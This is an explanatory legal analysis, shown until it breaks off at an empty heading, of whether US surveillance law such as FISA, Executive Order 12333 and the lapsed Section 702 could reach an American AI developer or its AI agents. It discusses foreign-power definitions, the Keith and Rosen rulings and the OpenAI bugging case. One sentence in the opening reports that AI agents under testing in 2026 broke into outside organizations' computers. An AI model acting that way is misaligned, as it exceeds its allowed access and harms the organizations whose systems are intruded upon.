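# Could a US AI developer or its AI systems become a lawful target of intelligence surveillance?

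## How US law decides who may be watched for intelligence purposes

Intelligence surveillance is the secret collection of people's communications to learn about foreign affairs and threats to the country, rather than to convict anyone of a crime. Two texts mainly govern it in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers surveillance inside the country. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, covers most of what the agencies do overseas. Congress passed FISA after Senate investigators found that the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had spent years watching Americans at home, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War, without a judge's approval. Congress therefore required the government to link an American to a "foreign power" before targeting that person with a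 FISA order. FISA defines the term by listing seven kinds of body, such as a foreign government or an international terrorist group.

Artificial intelligence raises two questions that the drafters of the 1978 law did not face. The first is whether the government could lawfully aim this kind of surveillance at an American frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, because its systems endanger national security. The second is whether the government could lawfully aim it at an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction, while the agent runs inside an American company. The second question seemed hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into the computers of outside organizations. The answers to both questions depend on how the rules work for ordinary people and companies.

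### Three routes to a person's messages

The most familiar route to surveillance is the criminal wiretap law, Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control Act of 1968, which investigators use to hear calls or read messages as they are sent. A senior Justice Department official approves the request, and a federal judge decides whether to grant it. The judge must find probable cause (a reasonable basis in fact, well short of proof) to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime listed in the statute, and that the tap will pick up messages about that crime. The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, or that they appear likely to fail or to be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it. This route matters for AI companies because the suspect needs no foreign connection and the listed crimes include felony computer hacking.

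People named in a wiretap order usually learn of it eventually, because the judge must have them notified within 90 days after the order ends, though a judge can postpone this for good reason. To get messages already stored on a company's servers, investigators need only a search warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. Investigators serve the warrant on the provider. They don't have to tell the account holder, and they can ask a court to forbid the provider from doing so.

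A FISA order comes from a different court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), a panel of federal judges that hears the government's applications in secret, usually with nobody arguing for the target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) sets out the steps. A federal officer, with the Attorney General's approval, swears to the facts behind the belief that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using the account, phone line or place the government wants to watch. The application also describes the information sought, states how long the surveillance will last and proposes "minimization procedures", which are rules to limit what the agencies keep and share about Americans. The judge must then find probable cause about whom the target works for, rather than about a crime as in a criminal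 case.

The target of a FISA order normally never finds out about it. The government has to give notice only when it intends to use what it collected, or evidence derived from it, against someone in a trial or other official proceeding.

In narrow circumstances, the President, acting through the Attorney General, can authorize up to a year of surveillance without a court order. The Attorney General must certify under oath that the surveillance is aimed solely at channels that only foreign powers use, or at technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. The surveillance must also have no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' messages. Surveillance of an American AI company's email is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

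Courts are mostly not involved in surveillance conducted overseas. Executive Order 12333 assigns the intelligence agencies their tasks and lets them decide for themselves to collect foreign communications abroad, under procedures that the Attorney General approves. The agencies need an intelligence purpose, but no court reviews it, and they do not have to name a target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an article that argues for tighter limits, describes agencies taking entire datasets, such as all calls into and out of a country or all data passing through a foreign data center. In one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. An American company that stores data abroad may therefore have its messages collected even if no agency has targeted it.

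The order is stricter when an agency wants to target an American abroad. Before the agency uses any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the technique is directed against a foreign power or an agent of one. The order contains no rule about telling the person afterwards.

### Which agency does what

The FBI does most of the surveillance inside the United States. Because it is both a police force and the country's counterintelligence service, it can seek authority for surveillance under either criminal law or FISA. It is also the agency most likely to investigate an American AI company. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications.

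The CIA recruits human sources abroad and analyzes what other agencies collect. By statute it has no police powers, and Executive Order 12333 bars it from electronic surveillance inside the country except for a few technical purposes, such as testing and training. But it has run its own bulk collection programs, some of which, according to Just Security, gathered Americans' financial records. The Director of National Intelligence, a post that Jay Clayton held in late 2026, oversees and coordinates all these agencies but does not run wiretaps.

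### US persons

How much protection a person or organization gets depends heavily on whether they are a "US person". The U.S. Code defines the term to include citizens, permanent residents, associations with a substantial number of such members, and corporations incorporated in the United States. A company incorporated in Delaware is therefore normally a US person, regardless of who its customers are or where its servers are. It falls outside the definition only if it is one of certain kinds of foreign power, such as a body that a foreign government acknowledges directing and controlling.

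A FISA order can still target a US person, but the information the government seeks must be "necessary" to protecting the country or conducting its foreign affairs, whereas information about a foreigner need only relate to those ends. The order lasts at most 90 days before the government must return to the court. FISA's definition of "person" includes corporations and other groups, so a company can be a target separately from anyone who works there.

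### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let the government collect the communications of non-US persons it reasonably believed to be abroad, with the help of American companies and without a court order for each target. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, limiting what the agencies kept about Americans and searching the results. The FISA court approved these or ordered changes. The NSA then chose the targets itself, using "selectors" such as an email address or a phone number. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security.

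Section 702 is technically no longer law, because Congress let it expire in June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029, but on June 5 the Senate declined, 47 to 52, to take up the bill, according to a newsletter, Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. A short extension failed in the House on June 11, and on June 12 an automatic repeal removed all of FISA's Title VII, which contained Sections 702 to 705. Two disputes had complicated renewal. Members of both parties had long wanted the government to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Many Democrats also turned against renewal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official without national security experience, as temporary Director of National Intelligence.

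Collection continues after the repeal because the transition rules keep any existing order, authorization or directive in force until it expires. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and Representative Jamie Raskin said in CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* that it ends on March 17, 2027. The date comes from such accounts because FISA court orders are classified when issued. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the release of one of the court's opinions was almost two weeks past the legal deadline.

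Before the lapse, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that communications companies might stop cooperating if they thought they had lost their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter surveillance limits, replied that a company that stopped would risk heavy fines and that the FISA court could compel it to cooperate at once. In 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to obey a directive that the government had issued under a forerunner of Section 702, even though that law had since expired. So far the Brennan Center looks right. Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected. He was asking Congress for renewal, so he had good reason to report a fall if there was one.

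Congress has done very little since. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry. The November elections gave supporters of renewal a reason to act sooner, because Democrats will control the new Congress from January and would probably attach stronger warrant rules to any renewal. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director have jointly asked for an extension before January. Two senior Democrats, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, also want renewal this year. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senator Ron Wyden opposes it without major reforms.

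Warner thinks renewal can pass only as part of a larger bill. The candidates are the annual defense bill and a bill to keep the government funded after December 11. Negotiators were still discussing the funding bill on December 2 and had not decided whether it would include the defense bill, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*.

If Congress passes nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate FISA order for each target whose messages it now collects under Section 702. Two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". The repeal also covers Sections 703 to 705, which had required a FISA court order before an agency targeted a US person abroad. Once the remaining orders under those sections expire, the main protection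 for an American AI engineer posted to London would seem to be the Attorney General's finding under Executive Order 12333, at least where the agency collects outside the United States. This is an inference from the text of the repeal, not a court ruling.

### One company in three positions

In news reports, "surveillance of tech companies" can mean quite different things. A frontier developer might be incorporated in Delaware and have chatbot users all over the world.

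Suppose one of those users is an arms dealer in Dubai whom the NSA has targeted under the surviving certification. The government directs the company to hand over his conversations, and the company has to help even though nobody suspects it of anything. It can challenge the directive before the FISA court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. This applies only if a chatbot company counts as an "electronic communication service provider", the class of business that such directives bind. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could widen or narrow that definition if it revives the section, and one pending Senate bill would narrow it.

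The arms dealer then emails the company's sales staff about a bulk discount, and someone replies. The NSA collects the reply because it went to a target's inbox. This is called incidental collection. The company's words are now in a government database, although the company was never the target. The FBI has run millions of searches for information about Americans in databases that include Section 702 material, and the FISA court found its violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". However, intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label, and the agencies are supposed to delete most unreviewed material about Americans after five years. Section 702 also forbade the government to target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the mail of a particular person in the United States, so the NSA could not lawfully have targeted the arms dealer in order to read the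 company's email.

An AI company becomes a target only when the government wants information about the company itself. If the FBI believed that the company's managers were passing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to a foreign intelligence service, it would need a FISA order to target the company. To get one, it would have to show probable cause that the company is an agent of a foreign power. If the court agreed, it would order another business, perhaps the company's email host, to assist with the surveillance.

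The law also treats these positions differently after the surveillance. Under FISA, an "aggrieved person" is the target or anyone else whose communications the surveillance picked up, and an aggrieved person can ask a court to suppress the evidence. A company that only hands over a customer's messages is not an aggrieved person. It knows about the surveillance, which the customer normally does not, and must keep it secret.

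### Four answers

Technology companies are already subject to compelled assistance and incidental collection, but whether AI developers and their AI agents can be targeted is an open question. Little published commentary addresses it, so parts of the argument rely directly on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

One view is that existing law allows surveillance of a domestic AI company or its agents only if the government can show a link to a foreign power. A rival view is that existing law allows more surveillance than it seems to, because foreign links are easy to find in the AI industry and some security rules outside FISA use broader terms. Others want Congress to create a new surveillance power for AI developers and systems that endanger the country. A fourth group wants Congress to require developers to report to the government or admit inspectors, openly and under general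 rules, instead of having them watched in secret.

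## The view that a purely domestic developer is out of reach

The argument that existing law cannot reach a purely American developer rests on FISA's definitions. The statute has closed lists of what counts as a foreign power and what counts as an agent of one. If a company fits neither list, a judge cannot approve surveillance of it, however dangerous its products are. No court is known to have applied the lists to an AI developer, so this reading of the statute is not settled law.

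Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware has trained a model that can take down power grids. Its owners and staff are all American citizens, and it has no customers or investors abroad. The managers know about this capability and are hiding it from the government, but they have no plan to use it against anyone.

### The seven kinds of foreign power

Much of FISA's list of foreign powers, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, clearly does not cover the Delaware company. The company is not a foreign government or part of one, and no foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling it, as one might with a state airline. It is not a "faction of a foreign nation", a phrase the drafters meant for groups fighting over foreign territory, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization in the 1970s. It is also not a "foreign-based political organization", such as a foreign political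 party.

The clauses on factions and political organizations also exclude any group "substantially composed" of US persons. The drafters took "substantially" to mean a significant share, which could be less than half. So even a developer with many foreign researchers would normally fall outside these two clauses.

A company also counts as a foreign power if a foreign government secretly directs and controls it. This clause has no exception for groups of Americans, because Congress wanted to reach front companies that foreign spy services set up in the United States. But the drafters meant it to cover only companies so heavily influenced by a foreign government that they give up their independent judgment. A company doesn't qualify merely because its interests match a foreign government's, and neither does a law firm that represents one. The managers of a purely domestic developer take no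 orders from abroad, so the clause doesn't cover it.

The weapons clause covers an entity "not substantially composed of United States persons" that engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. It does not cover the Delaware company, because the company's people are American. Even if nearly all of them were foreign, the clause would apply only if the model were a weapon of mass destruction. FISA's definition covers explosive, incendiary and poison gas devices that can cause mass casualties, and weapons that can kill or seriously injure many people with toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. Software that can black out a region is none of these, even though a long winter blackout could kill many people.

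A model that could help someone design a deadly virus comes closer to meeting the definition, which includes weapons that have the "capability" to kill, whether or not anyone intends it. But a biological weapon must involve a biological agent or toxin, and model weights do not contain one. The proliferation must also be international, which is hard to show if the company keeps its model in a US data center.

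### Terrorism by Americans

This view is hardest to reconcile with the clause covering "a group engaged in international terrorism" or in preparing for it, which has no nationality test. An early version of the bill included only foreign-based groups, but the House drafters removed that limit because some terrorist groups had no identifiable base and others operated abroad from bases in the United States. A group made up entirely of Americans can therefore be a "foreign power" even with no foreign government behind it.

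FISA's definition of international terrorism has three parts, and a group's conduct must meet all of them:

- There must be violent acts, or acts dangerous to human life, that break American criminal law or would break it if they took place here.
- The acts must appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by assassination or kidnapping.
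- The acts must take place entirely abroad, or must cross national borders in their means, in the people they appear intended to coerce, or in the places where the perpetrators operate or seek asylum.

The Delaware company does not meet this definition, because its managers have neither attacked anyone nor prepared to. A government lawyer might cite the company's secrecy as preparation, but secrecy on its own is weak evidence of preparing for acts that appear intended to coerce someone, as the definition requires. A company might hide a dangerous model to avoid regulation or bad publicity.

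If the managers threatened to black out Ohio unless Congress dropped a bill, they would probably meet the first two parts, since cutting power to hospitals endangers lives. They would not meet the third if everything took place inside the United States. The drafters deliberately left purely domestic terrorism to the criminal wiretap law. If the managers instead threatened to black out Ontario unless Canada changed its laws, the FISA court could treat their company as a foreign power.

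An attack on Ohio that ran through rented servers in Ireland would be harder to classify. The attackers' means would cross a border, which seems to satisfy the text. But many cyberattacks pass through computers in several countries, often by chance. If such routing were enough, there would be almost no distinction between domestic and international terrorism for attacks over the internet. A judge might require a more deliberate foreign element, though the text does not clearly include that requirement.

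An American group can qualify as a foreign power through cross-border terrorism alone, so FISA does not always require a tie to a foreign government or organization. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a dangerous capability does not make an American company a foreign power if nobody there is engaged in terrorism or preparing for it.

### Agents of a foreign power

A company that is not a foreign power can still be an agent of one. Some of FISA's definitions of an agent apply only to people who are not US persons. They cover, for example, foreigners who work in the United States as employees of a foreign power, and foreigners who act for a country that spies in the United States, when the circumstances suggest that they may spy there too. The Delaware company is a US person, so none of these definitions applies to it.

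A foreigner who engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction counts as an "agent of a foreign power" even if he works only for himself. In 2004 Congress made a similar exception for lone foreign terrorists, but it has since lapsed. Congress has therefore shown that it can drop the requirement of a foreign employer or sponsor, and it has done so only for people who are not US persons. That makes it hard to argue that a judge should drop the requirement for Americans.

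The remaining five descriptions apply to anyone, including American companies. The table shows the foreign link in each and the conduct to which "knowingly" applies.

| Conduct | Words that require a foreign link | What the person must do knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence gathering that involves or may involve a federal crime | "for or on behalf of a foreign power" | Engage in the gathering |
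| Other secret intelligence activities that involve or are about to involve a federal crime | "pursuant to the direction of an intelligence service or network of a foreign power" | Engage in the activities |
| Sabotage or international terrorism, or preparation for either | "for or on behalf of a foreign power" | Engage in the sabotage, terrorism or preparation |
| Use of a false identity to enter the country, or while in it | "for or on behalf of a foreign power" | Enter under the identity or assume it |
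| Help for, or conspiracy with, someone whose conduct fits one of the first three rows | None of its own, but the other person's conduct must have the foreign link | Aid, abet or conspire |

FISA defines sabotage by reference to a chapter of the federal criminal code that punishes people who damage utilities serving national defense with intent to obstruct that defense. If the Delaware company's managers used their model to cut the power to a naval base, they could well be guilty of sabotage. But they still wouldn't be agents of a foreign power, because they would have acted on their own behalf.

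The word "knowingly" narrows the list further. The drafters required a person to know what he is doing and that he is doing it for a foreign power, but not that it is illegal. Circumstantial evidence can be enough to show this knowledge. Suppose a foreign intelligence service rented access to the Delaware company's model through a shell company in Chicago. If the managers believed they were dealing with an ordinary American customer, they would not be knowingly helping a foreign power. The outcome is less clear if one junior employee knew the truth, because FISA's definitions include no rule for when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

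### What the government must show

A senior official must also certify that the surveillance seeks "foreign intelligence information", which comes in two main forms. The first is information that helps the country protect itself against certain threats, including attack, sabotage, terrorism and spying. The threat must come from a foreign power or its agent, with one recent exception for drug trafficking. The second is information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to national defense, security or foreign affairs.

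Details of the Delaware company's model would be extremely useful for national security, but they fit neither form, because they concern an American product and no foreign power is involved. If a foreign intelligence service tried to steal the model, emails in which the company's engineers discussed the break-in could be foreign intelligence information. But the government could not target the company to get those emails, because the victim of a theft is not the thief's agent. It would have to ask the company for the emails or target the thieves.

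Besides the finding about the target, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section requires a FISA judge to find probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each place or facility the government wants to monitor. The Delaware company's email system fails this test too, since only its American staff use it. The judge may consider the target's past and present conduct and its plans. None of the required findings concerns how much damage the target could do.

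When the target is a US person, the judge also reviews the official's certification, but can reject it only if it is "clearly erroneous". This standard is lenient, so an American company's main protection is the finding about whom it works for. The 90-day limit on orders applies to Americans whom the government targets as agents of a foreign power, but an order against a group that is itself a foreign power can last a year, even if the group is American.

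An emergency would not remove the need for a foreign link. The Attorney General can start surveillance before a judge approves it, but must reasonably determine that the facts would support an order, inform a judge at the time, and apply for the order within seven days. If officials learned that the Delaware company's model was about to cause a blackout, they could start surveillance sooner, but only against a target that a judge could approve.

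The FBI also could not get around the definitions by secretly searching the company's offices under FISA, because *50 U.S.C. § 1824*, which covers physical searches, requires the same finding about the target. And the government cannot treat a gap in FISA as permission to wiretap. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* chapter makes FISA and the criminal surveillance laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country, and it provides for criminal penalties and lawsuits.

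### Protected speech

FISA also has a safeguard for Americans who hold unpopular opinions. A judge may not treat a US person as a foreign power or an agent of one "solely upon the basis of activities protected by the first amendment". Congress included this rule in the original 1978 text (*Issuance of an Order*, Statutes at Large).

Suppose the Delaware company's chief executive campaigned against American limits on chip exports, and the Chinese government opposed the same limits. His speeches could not by themselves make him or his company a Chinese agent. But the word "solely" lets a judge consider speech alongside other conduct, as a federal court accepted in 2006 in the Rosen case. The rule may also leave some of an AI company's work unprotected. Publishing a research paper is plainly speech, but it is unsettled whether training a model or releasing its weights counts as speech.

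### The Keith case

The government could try to avoid FISA by claiming that the President has a constitutional power to protect the country from domestic threats. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that claim in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), six years before Congress passed FISA. Lawyers call it the Keith case, after the trial judge, Damon Keith.

*The Story of United States v. United States District Court (Keith)* (Morrison, 2009) describes a case involving "White Panther" radicals and famous civil liberties lawyers at a time of political unrest. Federal prosecutors had charged three men with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Before the trial, the defendants asked the government to disclose its electronic surveillance. Attorney General John Mitchell swore that agents had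 overheard Plamondon on wiretaps meant to protect the nation from "domestic organizations" that sought to "attack and subvert" the government. Mitchell's department had approved the wiretaps without going to a judge. Keith held that the wiretaps were unlawful and ordered the government to give Plamondon the records of his conversations.

In the Supreme Court, the government argued that judges lacked the expertise to assess security threats and that telling them about investigations would cause leaks. It also argued that ordinary warrant rules did not suit surveillance meant to gather intelligence rather than convict anyone. All eight justices who took part ruled against it. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Court that judges regularly handle difficult questions and keep secrets. He added that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a judge, there might not be probable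 cause.

The Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires a judge's approval before surveillance of this kind. Powell worried mainly that governments tend to suspect their strongest critics, and that "domestic security" is vague enough to cover almost anyone. He quoted Senator Philip Hart's fear that a President could declare draft dodgers or civil rights activists a danger to the nation.

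Powell described a domestic organization as one made up of American citizens and having "no significant connection with a foreign power". That description fits the Delaware company almost exactly. He admitted that some cases would be hard to classify because domestic groups and foreign agents work together to varying degrees. The Court expressly left open whether the President needs a warrant to watch foreign powers and their agents. Over the next few years, three federal appeals courts allowed warrantless surveillance for foreign intelligence purposes.

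The federal appeals court in Washington was stricter in *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975). The government had wiretapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group whose militant campaign against the Soviet Union worried officials responsible for foreign relations. The court required a warrant because the group was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. This is a useful precedent for a developer whose model alarms foreign governments, because it treats an American organization as domestic even when its actions cause serious trouble abroad.

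However, the Keith ruling lets Congress set separate standards for intelligence surveillance of domestic groups, as long as the standards are reasonable and a judge approves the surveillance first. Powell reasoned that security investigations often run for a long time, have targets that are hard to identify in advance, and aim to prevent harm rather than punish it. An application might allege different facts from those in a criminal case and go to a specially designated court. The deadlines and reporting rules might also be looser.

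### Why Congress kept the foreign link

In 1978 Congress created a special court much like the one Powell had suggested, but only for foreign intelligence. The history of presidential wiretapping helps explain why. In 1940 President Roosevelt authorized wiretaps of suspected subversives and spies, and told his Attorney General to limit them as far as possible to aliens. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew the authority in a letter that left out that limit, and Truman approved it. By 1954 another Attorney General was allowing the FBI to plant microphones wherever it thought the national interest required them.

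FISA's drafters wanted law-abiding Americans to be sure that the government could not wiretap them at home. They therefore required a connection to crime as well as a foreign link. The bill's first version had allowed surveillance of some Americans without any sign of a crime, and the drafters rewrote it after critics objected. They did not require proof of a completed offense, because they thought counterintelligence officers had to act earlier than the police. Americans who gather intelligence for a foreign power can be targeted if their activities "may involve" a crime. The drafters accepted this looser test for foreign spying but left groups engaged in purely domestic terrorism to the criminal law.

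The drafters of the 1978 law were not thinking about a company with software that could black out a continent. Much of their concern was protecting political dissent, and a developer hiding such a model is not much like a protest group. This is a fair criticism of the law but a weak reason for a judge to read its definitions more broadly. Congress chose a list of conduct and connections, and it could have included domestic groups that pose a grave danger but did not. The risk of abuse also remains, because a President in a dispute with an AI company could easily describe the company as a threat to the country.

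### What criminal law can reach

The FBI can still investigate the Delaware company under criminal law, which requires no foreign link. If the managers agreed to black out Ohio and began preparing, agents could seek a wiretap before the attack, because the criminal wiretap law lists sabotage among the crimes it covers.

But the application must give details of a "particular offense", and the managers in the example may not have committed one. No federal law appears to make it a crime merely to train a model that can take down a power grid, or to keep quiet about it. If the managers lied to federal investigators about the model, that could be a crime, and the FBI could seek a search warrant for evidence of the lie. If the managers deceived their investors, agents might get a wiretap to investigate fraud, but it would have to target messages about the fraud rather than everything the company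 knew about its model. If the managers deceive nobody and plan no attack, the FBI may have no offense to put in its application.

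## The view that a foreign link is easier to find than it looks

Real frontier developers usually have more foreign ties than the Delaware company. They employ engineers from many countries, accept money from foreign state funds and meet foreign ministers to discuss data centers. The rival view is that the government could use such ties to satisfy FISA. Some people think the law allows this, while civil liberties writers mostly warn that officials might stretch the law to do it. Those writers were discussing lobbyists, journalists and protesters, so applying their arguments to an AI developer is an extrapolation.

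### The Rosen ruling

The boldest version of the argument is that a person can be an "agent of a foreign power" without any connection to one. It rests on a 2006 ruling in the prosecution of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two former officials of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group. The indictment accused them of conspiring with Lawrence Franklin, a Defense Department employee, to share national defense information with people who had no right to it. Rosen and Weissman allegedly learned secrets from Franklin and other officials and repeated them to journalists, policy analysts and foreign officials.

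The government had obtained FISA orders during the investigation and wanted to use the results at trial. The defendants argued that they had never been agents of a foreign power, and asked the trial judge, T. S. Ellis, to show them the secret applications and throw out the evidence. Ellis read the applications in private, made his own assessment of probable cause and rejected both requests (Ellis, 2006, *United States v. Weissman*).

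FISA does not define "clandestine intelligence gathering activities", so Ellis looked at what Congress had written about the phrase in 1978 and concluded that the drafters had the espionage laws in mind. He read the phrase as one that would include collecting or transmitting material "not generally available to the public". He also quoted a Senate report's statement that Americans must remain free to exchange views with foreign governments without fear of surveillance. But he noted that this protection covers only lawful activity, so a judge could approve surveillance of a lobbyist who might also be involved in unlawful intelligence gathering. Ellis found "ample probable cause" that the targets were agents of a foreign power, apart from their lobbying.

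Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought that Ellis had rewritten the definition. On his reading, the FBI could now use FISA against anyone who unlawfully gathered restricted information, even for purely private reasons. He noted that prosecutors had conceded the two men were not acting for a foreign power. A former FBI official told him that the ruling would not easily apply to ordinary reporting, because journalists normally lack the intent the espionage laws require. But the official agreed that a person could now be an "agent" with no actual connection to a foreign power. FindLaw's *The Further Dangers of Secrecy* gave a similar warning.

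The opinion does not support this reading. Ellis quoted the relevant parts of the definition, including the words "for or on behalf of a foreign power", and never wrote that a judge could ignore them. The passage that worried Aftergood dealt with a different question, whether lobbying protects a person from surveillance, and there Ellis shortened the test to "unlawful clandestine intelligence activities" without repeating the foreign element. The prosecution's concession does not settle the matter either, because the FISA court had to decide only whether there was probable cause when the FBI applied, and a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong.

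However, Aftergood had noticed a gap in Ellis's reasoning. Ellis explained his finding by citing probable violations of the Espionage Act, which a person can commit without working for any foreign power. He did not say what tied the two men to one. The Jerusalem Post reported that he did not name the country, although other court documents pointed to Israel. The evidence of a link may well be in the classified applications, but nobody outside the government and the courts can check.

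Ellis's ruling as a district judge does not bind other judges, including those on the FISA court. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, so no appeals court reviewed his decision on the surveillance. Another judge could still find it persuasive. Ellis's broad account of intelligence gathering may matter more for AI companies than the dispute over the foreign link. An engineer who copies unreleased model weights is collecting material that is not generally available to the public. Although the weights are not government secrets, he probably fits the definition if he copies them for a foreign government, because stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime.

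Even if Aftergood were right, the Delaware company would probably still not be a lawful target, because it is hard to describe its managers' silence about their own product as gathering intelligence.

### An employee who works for a foreign state

A foreign intelligence service that wants a developer's secrets could recruit one of the developer's employees, and the employee would then be the target of surveillance. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes an example from another industry. Prosecutors accused the two employees of looking up private information about Twitter users and giving it to Saudi officials. They charged the individuals, not Twitter, as illegal foreign agents. A jury convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022.

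It is often unclear whether an employee is working for a foreign state, as a recent case at OpenAI illustrates. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he hid an encrypted audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

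Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The charge comes from the criminal wiretap law, which forbids private bugging and sets rules for police wiretaps. The charge does not require prosecutors to prove any foreign connection.

Senior officials nevertheless treated the arrest as a counterintelligence matter. Clayton spoke of "foreign threats" to American intellectual property, although the complaint does not allege spying. In October prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and baby to fly there the day after his arrest. But they did not claim to know his motive. *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI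 case*, in The Straits Times, quotes a filing in which they wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, "or both".

By November, prosecutors had found more recordings but still had not alleged spying. They said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage or acted as an agent of a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A few days later, they reported finding dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer and said he had communicated frequently with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making them. In a filing three days earlier, his lawyer had argued that he had "no special or covert ties" to that government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug,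 US says* (2026).

On November 24 Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. In December prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

If the FBI had wanted a FISA order against Alfozan, it would have needed probable cause to believe that he was knowingly gathering intelligence for or on behalf of the Saudi government. His green card makes him a US person despite his Saudi citizenship, so the looser definitions for foreigners would not apply. The alleged recordings would be good evidence of secret gathering, and probably of a crime, but it would be harder to show that he was doing it for the Saudi government. A friendship with a prince and a job offer are weak evidence of that,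 since the Senate report that Ellis quoted protects ordinary contact with foreign officials.

A judge who saw all the October allegations together might still have found probable cause, because the standard requires only a fair probability. An application would be much harder to defend after prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he was a foreign agent.

### A company under foreign control

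If a foreign government secretly directs and controls an AI company, the company itself can be targeted as a foreign power. A large foreign investment is not enough. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI shortly before Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Humain and xAI had also announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Deals of this size probably give an investor some influence. But to treat the American company as a foreign power, the US government would have to show that Saudi officials were giving the orders and that the managers had stopped making their own decisions, which nobody appears to have alleged.

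The definition is harder to apply if a foreign state fund appoints most of a company's directors but does not use its power to give the managers orders. FISA refers to an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, which suggests that the government must actually give orders. A government lawyer could reply that managers who know the owner can dismiss them do not need to be told what to do. The text does not settle whether unused power is enough.

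A company incorporated in the United States remains a US person even if it is under secret foreign control, so the FBI would still have to meet the stricter "necessary" standard for information about Americans. This rule gives a company with a hidden foreign owner more protection than one with an acknowledged foreign owner, but it also protects American companies that the government wrongly suspects of being fronts.

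A company might also become a target without being under anyone's control. Suppose an independent developer broke American export laws by secretly sending its model weights to a foreign intelligence service in return for cheap electricity. Because Ellis's account of intelligence gathering includes "transmission", a government lawyer could argue that the company was an agent of a foreign power. The company could answer that selling its own product, even illegally, is commerce rather than intelligence gathering. The government's argument would be stronger if the weights went to a spy agency through a shell company than if they went to an ordinary foreign customer.

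Foreign subsidiaries have less protection than their American parents. A developer's Irish subsidiary, for example, appears not to be a US person because it is incorporated in Ireland. While the surviving certification lasts, the NSA could in principle target the subsidiary's accounts in Dublin under Section 702 without a separate court order. But the agency would have to expect to obtain foreign intelligence information, and facts about an American model usually do not qualify.

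### Conversations with a foreign target

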